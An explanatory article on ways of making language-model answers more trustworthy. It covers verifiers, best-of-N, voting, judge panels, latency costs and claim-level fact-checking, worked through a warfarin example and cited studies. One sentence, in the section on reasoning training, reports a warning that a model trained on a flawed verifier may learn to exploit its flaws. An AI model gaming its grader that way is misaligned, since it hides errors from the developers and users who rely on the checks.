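# Checking a language model's answers or shaping its reasoning: what makes answers more trustworthy

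## What do checking an answer and shaping the reasoning behind it each do?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People now ask medical and legal questions of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on these models. A wrong answer tends to read as smoothly as a right one, so developers have built two broad kinds of safeguard. Output checking means evaluating an answer, either once it is complete or while it is being written, and then releasing, withholding, replacing or correcting it. Shaping reasoning means changing how the model arrives at an answer, by training the model or restricting what it may write. Both often rely on a verifier, a program or second model that checks whether an answer, or one step of it, is right.

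### How a model writes

The unit of writing is the token, a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the words "So long and thanks for" as their example: "all" gets a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. The program draws one token according to those odds, adds it to the text and repeats the step with the longer text. After "all", the word "the" stands at .77, so the chance of getting "all the" is .44 × .77, or about .34. The same multiplication runs to the end of the answer:

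P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × P(token 3 | question, tokens 1 and 2) × …

A question therefore has a spread of possible answers rather than a single stored one. Some are more likely than others, and the program draws one each time someone asks. Developers can narrow the spread by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the .44 probability of "all" rises to .58 and the .08 probability of "that" drops to .02. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token, which makes the text dull and repetitive, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers.

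Even at temperature zero, the answers can vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The order matters because computers round as they go. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A tiny difference like this can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token.

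Each new token depends on all the text before it, so what a model writes before its answer can change the answer. Reasoning models use this by writing out their working, which papers call a chain of thought, before they answer. Asked whether two medicines are safe to take together, such a model might write that the first slows clotting and that the second raises the risk of bleeding. Those sentences make "no" a more likely first word for the answer. A mistaken sentence affects the answer just as strongly, but makes a wrong one more likely.

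Developers train models to produce useful reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, and a scoring program grades each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, to make high-scoring text more likely. When the right answer is known, the grade can come from what *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a verification function, with no human rater involved. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained this way. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), its rewards depended on accuracy and format, and it was trained with GRPO, an algorithm that compares answers to the same question with one another. For example, if the model writes eight answers, six of them right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average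 score is 0.75. The six right answers score above the average, so the algorithm makes their tokens more likely and those of the two wrong answers less likely.

An outcome reward scores only the final answer. It strengthens whatever reasoning came before a right answer, including flawed reasoning that reached the answer by luck. A process reward grades each step of the reasoning.

### What "trustworthy" covers

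*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, including privacy and fairness, and treats "valid and reliable" as the basis for the others. A narrower definition is enough for a single answer to a factual question. Such an answer is trustworthy if it is correct, is supported by evidence, and states any doubt.

Someone on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, might ask a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. The correct answer is no, unless a doctor has agreed, because ibuprofen increases the chance of bleeding, according to *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, a patient page from the NHS, Britain's public health service. A supported answer cites a source that contains this advice, preferably a recent one; the NHS last reviewed this page in April 2022 and had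 planned its next review for April 2025. If the person then asks about herbal remedies, the answer is less certain. The NHS warns against St John's wort but has too little information to call other remedies safe with warfarin, and a trustworthy answer would include that uncertainty.

A correct answer can also be incomplete. "Paracetamol is safe with warfarin" agrees with NHS advice but omits that taking more than four 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, for more than a few days, may slow clotting. A verifier with only "safe" or "unsafe" in its answer key would still mark the answer correct.

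Some developers include openness about doubt in the rules they write for their models. In the constitution for its Claude models, quoted in the essay *Model Integrity and Character*, Anthropic asks for "calibrated uncertainty" based on evidence and sound reasoning. Anthropic applies its honesty norms only to sincere assertions, so a one-sided essay written at a user's request does not break them.

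### Four places to intervene

Developers first train the model by collecting questions about medicines with known answers, letting it attempt them and rewarding the attempts that match. If this goes well, a model that gave the right warfarin answer seven times in ten might then give it nine times in ten. The improvement can carry over to pairs of drugs that never came up in training. Training only changes the odds, however, so one user in ten would still get the wrong answer. It also cannot cover a warning that regulators issue after it ends. Most of the work happens before deployment, but training can also make users wait longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer on average as its training went on, and every extra token takes time to generate.

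Developers can also limit what a model generates without changing its parameters. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) surveys decoding methods, which alter the probabilities while the model is writing. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot might have to begin every answer with "yes", "no" or "ask". Suppose the model gave those words probabilities of .30, .45 and .15, with the remaining .10 spread over other openings. The limit removes the other openings and scales up the three that are left to .33, .50 and .17. Every answer now begins with one of the three words, but "no" is still one and a half times as likely as "yes". Other limits cap the length of the reasoning or prescribe its form. All of these limits count as shaping reasoning because they affect how the model produces the answer.

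A program can check an answer as the model writes it, perhaps a sentence at a time. If the model opens with "Yes, ibuprofen is fine with warfarin", the program can stop it there and make it start again. If the program acts too late, the false sentence is already on the user's screen. But if it stops the model at a bare "Yes", it may throw out a good answer, because the sentence might have continued "if your doctor has agreed", which the NHS page supports.

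A check on the finished answer has the most information to work with, because the verifier can compare every claim with the NHS page. It can then release the answer, withhold it, correct the faulty sentence or replace it with "ask a pharmacist". It can also choose between answers, as in best-of-N, where the model writes N answers to the same question and the system keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Choosing doesn't help if all N are wrong, and the user has to wait for both the writing and the check.

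| Where the method acts | What it can change | What it cannot change | When the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The odds of every later answer | Facts that are newer than the training; the luck of a single draw | Mostly before deployment; on each answer too if the reasoning gets longer |
| Limits on generation | Which tokens the model may write, and how many | What the model has learned about the subject | On each answer, during the writing |
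| Checks during writing | The rest of the answer, once an error shows | Text that the user has already read | On each answer, during the writing |
| Checks on the finished answer | Whether the user sees the answer, and in what form | The range of answers that the model can produce | On each answer, after the writing |

The two families overlap in places. Models trained to reason often check themselves as they write. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own account of its training, reports that self-verification "appeared to emerge organically". Words such as "wait" or "alternatively" often mark these checks. A model asked about taking ibuprofen with warfarin might write that ibuprofen is a common painkiller and therefore fine, then write "wait" and mention bleeding. This is a check in the everyday sense, but it belongs with shaping reasoning because training produced it and no separate program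 decides whether to release the answer. The distinction matters in practice because the same parameters produce both the claim and the check, so a gap in what the model learned about warfarin can make both wrong. Verifiers can also belong to both families, since a program that scores answers during training can filter them after the model is released.

### Measuring the wait

Three of the four places add work while somebody is waiting. Engineers call the wait latency and measure it in three ways. Time to first token runs from sending the question to the first piece of text. Time per token is the average gap between tokens after that. End-to-end latency runs until the last token arrives. The three fit together in a formula that NVIDIA's *Metrics* sets out:

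end-to-end latency = time to first token + time per token × (number of tokens − 1)

In its interactive test of the model GPT-OSS 120B, MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind the MLPerf speed tests, requires systems to produce the first token within 2.0 seconds for at least 99% of requests and limits them to 15 milliseconds per token. Answers in that test average 1,250 tokens. An answer of that length at both limits takes 2.0 + 0.015 × 1,249, or about 20.7 seconds. NVIDIA warns that some tools include the first token when averaging the gap between tokens and others leave it out, so comparisons between tools need care.

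Given these numbers, the position of a check greatly affects how long a user waits. A user who watches the text appear waits two seconds for the first words. If the system holds back the whole answer to check it, the wait is 20.7 seconds plus the time for the check. Gaikwad (2026) notes in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a draft set of definitions, that time to first token equals end-to-end latency whenever the text arrives all at once. Slower writing is easier to tolerate. Gaikwad calculates that at 50 milliseconds per token, English text appears at about 900 words a minute, several times faster than most people read.

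Written reasoning also delays the answer. At 15 milliseconds per token, 2,000 tokens of reasoning add 30 seconds. Because a model can start reasoning almost immediately but answer much later, Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* also records the time to the first answer token, which includes the time spent reasoning.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about medicines and gets 800 right. A verifier then checks every answer, accepting 40 of the 200 wrong ones and rejecting 80 of the 800 right ones. Its false accept rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 20%. Its false reject rate, the share of right answers it rejects, is 10%. Users see the 760 accepted answers, so coverage, the share of questions that still get an answer, is 76%. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 720 out of 760, or 94.7%.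 The verifier gain is the improvement over the unfiltered model's 80%, here 14.7 percentage points.

Papers often report the same results in terms of risk. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) defines coverage as (C + E)/N and selective risk as E/(C + E), where C is the number of right answers released, E is the number of wrong answers released and N is the total number of questions. Selective risk is one minus precision, so it is 5.3% in the example.

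A verifier can reach very high precision by rejecting nearly every answer, so *Trust but Verify* (2026) compares precision at a given level of coverage. Precision also depends on how often the model is right. If the same verifier checks a model that is right only half the time, it passes 450 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and precision falls to 82%.

Most verifiers give a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off. A stricter cut-off lets through fewer wrong answers but also rejects more right ones. Gaikwad notes the same trade-off in filters for harmful content, where stricter filtering means fewer violations but more refusals of harmless requests. The usual starting point is a rule that the engineer C. K. Chow derived in 1970. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as weighing the harm of an error against the harm of declining to answer. In the example,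 the verifier removes 160 wrong answers and 80 right ones, so it is worth using whenever a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right one does good. That is surely true of advice about warfarin but may not be true of a pub quiz. If a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right one is good, the unfiltered model scores 800 − 1,800 = −1,000, while the filtered one scores 720 − 360 = +360. This calculation counts a withheld answer as zero, which favours the filter, because a patient who gets no answer may take the ibuprofen anyway.

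Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. If a model states 90% confidence in each of 200 answers, about 180 should be right. If only 150 are, its accuracy is 75% and it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Good calibration does not by itself help users find errors. A model that gets 800 of 1,000 answers right could state 80% confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but its users would not know which 200 were wrong.

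## How much does accuracy rise when a verifier filters or picks finished answers?

Developers have four common ways to improve on a single finished answer. The simplest is withholding, in which the verifier checks one answer and the user sees it only if it passes. In resampling, also called rejection sampling, the model keeps writing new answers until the verifier accepts one. Best-of-N keeps the answer that the verifier scores highest out of N. Majority vote returns the answer that the model gives most often, so it needs no verifier. How much each method raises accuracy depends mostly on which mistakes the verifier accepts and on whether the questions are about equally hard.

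### The formula for a single check

Let p be the model's accuracy, T the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and F the false accept rate. Among all the answers, a share pT is right and passes the check, and a share (1 − p)F is wrong and passes anyway. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives the precision:

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right (p = 0.70), and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers (T = 0.90) and 30% of the wrong ones (F = 0.30). Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 630 of the 700 right ones and 90 of the 300 wrong ones. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 630 out of 720, or 87.5%. Coverage, the share of all answers that are accepted, is 72%. The verifier gain, the rise in accuracy from 70% to 87.5%, is 17.5 percentage points.

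The calculation is easier in odds. Before the check, the odds of a right answer are 7 to 3. The verifier is three times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so the odds among accepted answers triple to 7 to 1. A lenient verifier that accepts 99% of right answers but also 66% of wrong ones would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

Withholding helps the people who read an accepted answer. It does nothing for the other 280, and the number of people who get a right answer falls from 700 to 630. Resampling tries to serve everyone. If all the questions are equally hard, every new attempt has the same chance of passing and the same odds of being right, so the model can fill the gaps at the same 87.5% precision. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact share of questions that end with a right answer after at most N attempts:

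share right = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the chance that the verifier accepts an answer, 0.72 in the example. Accuracy is 63% with one attempt, 80.6% with two and 85.6% with three. It can't exceed 87.5%, because more attempts give more chances to pass the check but don't make the check more reliable.

### When some questions are harder than others

Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half. Its overall accuracy is still 70%, and withholding still gives 87.5% precision because the total numbers of right and wrong answers are the same as before. Resampling gives only about 84.7%. It continues until every question has an answer, so its overall precision is the plain average of 98.3% on the easy questions and 71.1% on the hard ones. Withholding avoids this loss by leaving 43% of the hard questions unanswered, compared with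 13% of the easy ones.

Resampling rejected answers instead of withholding them can eliminate the entire gain in accuracy. If the model always gets 70% of the questions right and never gets the other 30%, withholding rejected answers still raises accuracy to 87.5% among the answers that remain. Resampling leaves it at 70%, because the model eventually produces a wrong answer that passes for every question it can't get right.

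A model's repeated attempts often fail on the same problems. Iyengar tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. On average, the model solves a problem in 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Adding a second model, Google's Gemma-7B, helps less than its different origin might suggest, because the two models tend to succeed on the same problems (their success rates have a correlation of 0.80).

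When questions vary in difficulty, each further attempt also produces a lower ratio of right to wrong answers among those the verifier accepts. In the half-easy, half-hard example, the verifier accepts 7 right answers for every wrong one in the first round. The second round covers only the questions whose first answers were rejected, and the ratio falls to 3.9. In the third it is 2.9. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the second round does more harm than good, so the model should stop after one attempt even if compute is unlimited.

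### Programs that pass their tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured resampling on computer code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. At the time, some researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by trying often enough. Code seemed well suited to this approach because programmers already check it with unit tests, small programs that run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with the right ones.

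Unit tests can pass incorrect programs. In one task, the model had to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers. To catch such cases, Stroebl and colleagues used two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers had written much more thorough tests. They sampled at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, filtered them with the original tests, and used the thorough tests to count how many of the programs that passed were correct.

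Answers that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For several of these models, the share of passing answers that were correct was lower than the accuracy of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, on a single unfiltered attempt. No amount of resampling could close that gap. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, which suggests that better tests would help a weak model more than extra attempts would.

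Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for errors. A working program scored 1 point, a faulty program that passed its tests lost between 0 and 8 points, and no program scored 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and later attempts went to hard tasks, where faulty programs were more likely to pass the tests. The decline was much slower for some models than for others, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

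Their ceiling applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers, but not to a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. A proof checker may reject or time out on a good proof, but the model can then write another.

Iyengar repeated part of this work in 2026 and found that as models get better, a larger share of their wrong programs passes the tests. This is compatible with the earlier result because Iyengar divides by the number of wrong programs, while precision divides by the number of programs that pass. Suppose a weak model writes 300 right programs out of 1,000, and the tests pass all of those and 10% of the 700 wrong ones. Precision is 300 out of 370, or 81%. If a strong model writes 900 right programs out of 1,000, and the tests pass all of those and 30% of the 100 wrong ones, precision is 900 out of 930, or 97%,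 because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. For verifiers that give scores, Iyengar traces the rise in the share of wrong programs that pass to the choice of cut-off, so a developer who upgrades the model should also measure the verifier again.

### Picking by score

Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer instead of accepting every answer above a cut-off. Iyengar shows that as N grows, accuracy approaches the precision of the answers with the very highest scores, which can be higher or lower than the precision of all accepted answers.

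In the earlier case where all questions are equally hard, suppose the verifier gives a high, medium or low score. Of 100 answers, 40 score high and 38 of those are right. Another 32 score medium, with 25 right, and 28 score low, with 7 right. If "accept" means a high or medium score, this is the same verifier as before. Best-of-5 gets 93.6% of questions right, and the limit is 95%. So the scores contain useful information that a yes-or-no check discards.

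Now suppose instead that the verifier gives high scores to some polished but wrong answers. Only 32 of the 40 high-scoring answers are right, compared with 31 of the 32 medium-scoring ones. The accept-or-reject figures are the same as before, so a developer who knows only T and F can't tell the two verifiers apart. But best-of-N accuracy now peaks at about 82% with three answers and then falls towards 80%, because a larger N makes it more likely that at least one of the answers is polished but wrong.

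*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that much of the theory of best-of-N assumes an accurate verifier, which is rarely available in practice. Unit tests miss unusual inputs, and the checkers in mathematics benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid ways to write an answer.

### Picking by vote

Taking a majority vote among one model's answers to a question removes fewer errors than it would if the errors were independent, because a model that misunderstands a question tends to misunderstand it every time. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) calculates that if five voters are each wrong 5% of the time and err independently, the majority is wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

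Voting helps when the right answer is the one the model gives most often. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets right 95% of the time, voting makes a right answer nearly certain. On one that it gets right 45% of the time, five votes lower accuracy to 41%, and with enough votes the wrong answer almost always wins. If half the questions are of each kind, five votes raise overall accuracy only from 70% to 70.3%, and a very large number of votes lowers it to 50%. When wrong answers are spread over many values, as they can be in arithmetic, the right answer can win with far less than half the votes.

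The figures below are for the invented model and verifier. Best-of-5 uses the verifier whose high scores are reliable, and majority vote assumes yes-or-no questions.

| Procedure | Questions answered | Right answers among those, equal difficulty | Right answers among those, half easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no check | 100% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Withholding | 72% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
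| Resampling without limit | 100% | 87.5% | 84.7% |
| Best-of-5 | 100% | 93.6% | 89.8% |
| Majority of five | 100% | 83.7% | 70.3% |

On the MATH problems, majority voting raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 27% to about 43%, and drawing more samples did not raise it further. Yet with enough samples, at least one answer was correct for 98% of the problems, so voting often missed correct answers that the model had generated.

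*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) notes that a strong verifier can pick out a right answer that is too rare among the samples to win a vote. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) finds that a verifier helps most on questions where only a minority of the samples are right.

Weighted voting combines votes with verifier scores. A program adds up the verifier's scores for each distinct answer and returns the answer with the highest total, so a single convincing wrong answer has to outscore several decent right answers combined. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) tested this with small models of 1.5 billion parameters on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Weighted voting consistently beat both majority vote and best-of-N once the model wrote eight or more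 answers per problem.

### Asking more than one verifier

If one verifier triples the odds of a right answer, a second might triple them again, provided it makes its mistakes independently of the first. In the first example, requiring two verifiers to agree would raise the odds from 7 to 1 to 21 to 1, or 95.5% precision, but coverage would fall to 59%.

Language models that act as judges mostly don't err independently. Iyengar reports that on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, a third of the wrong answers get past at least six of eight judges. If each judge independently accepted 30% of wrong answers, only about 1% would get past at least six.

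A larger panel can even lower precision. Suppose every judge accepts any given right answer 90% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 60% never pass, and the other 40% are convincing enough to pass each judge 75% of the time. A single judge then accepts 30% of wrong answers. The majority of a very large panel accepts all the right answers and all the convincing wrong ones, so F, the share of wrong answers accepted, rises from 30% to 40%, and precision drops from 87.5% to 85.4%. Iyengar's general rule is that a majority of judges lowers the ceiling whenever it raises F by a larger factor than it raises T. Real judges met that condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions.

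How judges check an answer can matter more than how many judges there are. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares two methods on proofs for problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. One method asks a model 16 times whether the whole proof is right and counts the votes to reject. The other has the model propose specific errors, then takes 16 votes on whether each error is real. The researchers used 100 valid proofs to set each method's cut-off for rejection, aiming to reject no more than 5% of valid proofs.

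Voting on whole proofs rejected none of the 58 wrong proofs in the test. Some of the valid proofs used to set the cut-off had received 16 out of 16 votes to reject, so any cut-off low enough to catch a wrong proof would also have rejected too many valid ones. The method that names specific errors rejected 45 of the 58 wrong proofs and 2 of the 50 valid ones. On this small test set, 46% of all the proofs were valid, compared with 79% of the proofs this method accepted. Naming errors also moves towards judging individual reasoning steps, which is the subject of separate research.

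Fixed rules such as "use the strongest model" or "ask more judges" are risky. Iyengar instead proposes collecting a small sample of questions with known answers, measuring how the model and verifier behave on them, and using the formulas to decide how to spend the budget. In tests on seven benchmarks, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

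### Which model should do the checking

The false accept rate depends on whose answers the verifier is checking. The most thorough study of this, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), tested 37 openly available models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 lines. Sixteen were base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training to answer questions. As a verifier, each model took the role of a teacher marking a student's answer, reasoning about it and then writing "correct" or "incorrect".

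Three of the nine benchmarks consist of generated puzzles: Sudoku, multiplying grids of numbers, and 3SAT, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Two test mathematics, using school-level problems from GSM8K and past AIME problems. The other four test common sense and knowledge of science and social science.

Lu and colleagues introduced verifier gain as a low-compute way to forecast what resampling would achieve. They tested it by running resampling with all 144 pairings of answering model and verifier from 12 of the smaller models. The answering model had up to ten attempts at each question, and its last attempt was used if the verifier rejected them all. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the link was stronger with ten attempts than with three. Verifier gain is therefore a good way to choose between verifiers, but it is less good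 for predicting the size of the improvement, because precision over a whole benchmark will usually overstate what resampling achieves when some questions are much harder than others.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, a little more from a verifier in the same family, such as a larger Qwen3 model checking a smaller one, and most from a verifier in another family. Better models did not gain more from checking themselves, and were more likely to accept wrong answers when those answers came from themselves or other models in their family.

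Part of the difference in gain comes from starting accuracy. A strong model that checks itself has few errors to remove, while the same model has more to remove when it checks weaker models from other families. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (T = 0.90) and 30% of wrong ones (F = 0.30), filtering raises accuracy by 25 points for a model that is right half the time and by 6.4 points for one that is right 90% of the time. The false accept rates are better evidence than the gains because they are measured only on wrong answers.

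Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the models' written solutions were by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's mistakes. Among pairs from different families, more similar models had clearly smaller gains. So a verifier seems to be more useful when it works differently from the model it checks, and coming from a different family is only a rough sign of that.

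### What reasoning training changes

Training a model to reason widened the gap between the gain from checking its own answers and the gain from checking those of other model families. Lu and colleagues compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Training improved average accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and by 35.4% for Qwen3. As verifiers, the trained models rejected fewer correct answers. But they also accepted more of their own wrong answers, and the verifier gain from self-checking shrank. The gain rose when they checked other families' answers, most for Qwen3.

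One explanation is that a trained model has already checked its work, so a second check by the same model may find few remaining errors. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This measure is crude because a model can write "wait" without checking anything. The model lines also differ in many other ways. The finding fits this explanation but doesn't rule out another, that the errors left after long reasoning are the ones the model is most likely to accept as correct.

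The models in the study are smaller and older than the leading systems of late 2026, so the sizes of the gains will not carry over directly. The advice to pair a strong reasoning model with a verifier that reasons differently probably still applies. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained on feedback from a flawed verifier may learn to exploit the flaws, which would make that verifier worse at filtering the model's answers.

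### Which tasks gain most

Verification helped most on Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and AIME in every pairing that Lu and colleagues examined. The puzzles benefited because they are easier to check than to solve. Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, while checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Multiplying two grids of numbers had no such shortcut in their tests, because the verifier more or less has to redo the multiplication to check the product.

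Verifiers raised accuracy least on questions of fact, because checking the answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Unless it can look answers up, a verifier would probably help less with medical and legal chatbots, where people most want protection from wrong answers. Results from mathematics and code are a poor guide to how much a filter would help these chatbots.

### Withholding is easier than correcting

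A verifier that spots a bad answer still has to do something about it. Asking the model to try again seems natural, but the retry can also spoil an answer that was right. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) works out when retries pay. In its terms, R is the share of wrongly answered questions that the retry gets right, and D is the share of correctly answered ones that it gets wrong, both counted only among the answers that the verifier flags. If the retry always replaces the flagged answer, then

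change in right answers = flagged wrong answers × R − flagged right answers × D

In the first example, the verifier flags 210 wrong answers and 70 right ones. If a retry fixes 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 30% of the right ones, the model gains 42 correct answers and loses 21. If it fixes only 10%, the model gains 21 and loses 21, so accuracy doesn't change even though three in four flags were correct. Hard questions are the most likely to fail the check, and R is lowest on them.

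*Detection Is Not Enough* shows that the gain can be small. On 1,319 questions, replacing every flagged answer gained 8 right answers. Running further tests to choose between the old answer and the new one gained 15, which raised accuracy from 27.82% to 28.96%. Neither change was statistically significant. In earlier trials on a separate set of questions, retrying flagged answers had gained 4.8 percentage points, while retrying the same number of randomly chosen answers had lost 2.7, so the flags did carry information, but the model couldn't make much use of it.

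In November 2026, InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* compared six kinds of check in a system that uses a language model to extract records. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records rather than recovering accuracy, so the output was more reliable but smaller. Fixed, rule-based checks did better than paying for another model. The article recommends replacing generated text with lookups where possible and tracking yield, which is how much usable output the whole system delivers, instead of accuracy alone. The invented verifier lowers yield, since users get right answers to 63% of all questions with it and 70% without it.

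## How well can automatic checks find false statements in a long answer?

A single verdict of right or wrong suits a number or a program, but chatbots often reply with several paragraphs that mix true and false statements. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies written by an early version of ChatGPT. The average sentence contained 4.4 separate facts, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts it did not. Overall, 58% of the facts had support, so rejecting whole biographies would have discarded more supported facts than unsupported ones.

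Automatic checks test the claims in a long answer one at a time. Some compare each claim with a source, and others test whether the model repeats the claim when asked again. A statistical method called conformal filtering then sets how doubtful a claim must be for a program to delete it.

### From an answer to a list of claims

Min and colleagues designed FActScore to grade models, but many later fact-checkers follow the same steps. A language model first splits the answer into short statements that each contain one piece of information. "Warfarin, approved in 1954, slows clotting and is safe with ibuprofen" becomes three claims: the date, the effect and the advice. A search program then looks for relevant passages in a chosen source, which for FActScore was Wikipedia. Another model reads the passages beside each claim and answers "True or False?". The score is a simple share:

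FActScore = supported claims / all claims in the answer

If the passages support the date and the effect but not the advice, the answer scores 2/3. To filter the answer, a program deletes the unsupported claim or has the model rewrite it, then joins the remaining claims back into prose.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches Google instead of Wikipedia. They tested it on LongFact, which *IUQ* (2026) describes as 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that ask for long, detailed answers. The wider search takes more work. One sentence can turn into tens of claims, and each claim needs several searches and calls to a model, according to *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025).

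Splitting an answer into claims works well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 claims with the answers they came from. Only one claim misstated its answer. Another 13 were impossible to understand on their own, as "he won it again" would be. But earlier studies reviewed in *ElementCheck* (2026) found that how finely a program splits the text can change the verdicts.

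### How many false claims the checkers catch

In the easiest test, the checker gets the right document and doesn't have to search for evidence. LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark, contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each paired with a document and labeled by humans. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) used it to test a system that puts each claim to two or three models from different companies and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree. In November 2026, the system matched the best published checker on this benchmark. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system, but they released its verdict on every claim.

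On average across the 11 datasets, the system kept 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones. One of its models, used alone, kept 89.1% and caught 66.6%, so much of the difference is that the full system rejects claims more readily. If an answer had 30 claims, three of them unsupported, the system would catch all three only 46% of the time (0.772³), assuming average rates and independent misses. It would also reject about five of the 27 supported claims.

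The averages hide large differences between kinds of text. The table applies the published rates for five of the datasets and assumes that a program deletes every claim the system does not confirm.

| Text (dataset) | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims deleted | All claims deleted | Supported share before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text written from supplied documents (RAGTruth) | 91% | 15% | 21% | 92% → 99% |
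| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 89% | 10% | 43% | 59% → 92% |
| Answers from AI search engines (ClaimVerify) | 69% | 14% | 29% | 73% → 88% |
| News summaries of several sentences (AggreFact-CNN) | 58% | 5% | 10% | 90% → 95% |
| Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 60% | 40% | 43% | 80% → 86% |

On RAGTruth, two of every three claims the program deleted would be supported, because supported claims outnumber unsupported ones twelve to one. On ExpertQA, it would delete 43% of the claims to raise the supported share by six points. The other leading checkers do no better there. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims kept and the share of unsupported claims caught, is about 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

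When the checker has to find its own evidence, its accuracy depends heavily on the subject. Obeso and colleagues planted false details in paraphrased Wikipedia passages and had Claude 4 Sonnet check them with web search. The model found 80.6% of the 904 false details and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged ones.

Medical answers are much harder to check. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used MedExpert, a set of 540 questions and model-written answers about mental health and prenatal care in which clinicians had marked the false passages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 checked the claims against passages from a collection of 30.3 million, using the best of four search methods. It refuted only 17% of the errors that clinicians had marked, or 45% if verdicts of "no evidence" and "ambiguous" also count. On a smaller set that five clinicians double-checked,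 the corresponding figures were 25.6% and 55.8%. The same system refuted 81% of the false claims in SciFact, a set of expert-written statements drawn from research papers.

On the medical answers, raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high used eight times as many reasoning tokens but caught the same 25.6% of errors in the double-checked set. Searching Google instead of the medical collection lowered the share caught to 17.4%. The open model Mistral Small 3 caught 34.9%, but some of its extra catches were probably lucky, since only 64% of its written justifications were sound at every step, compared with 89% of GPT-5.4's.

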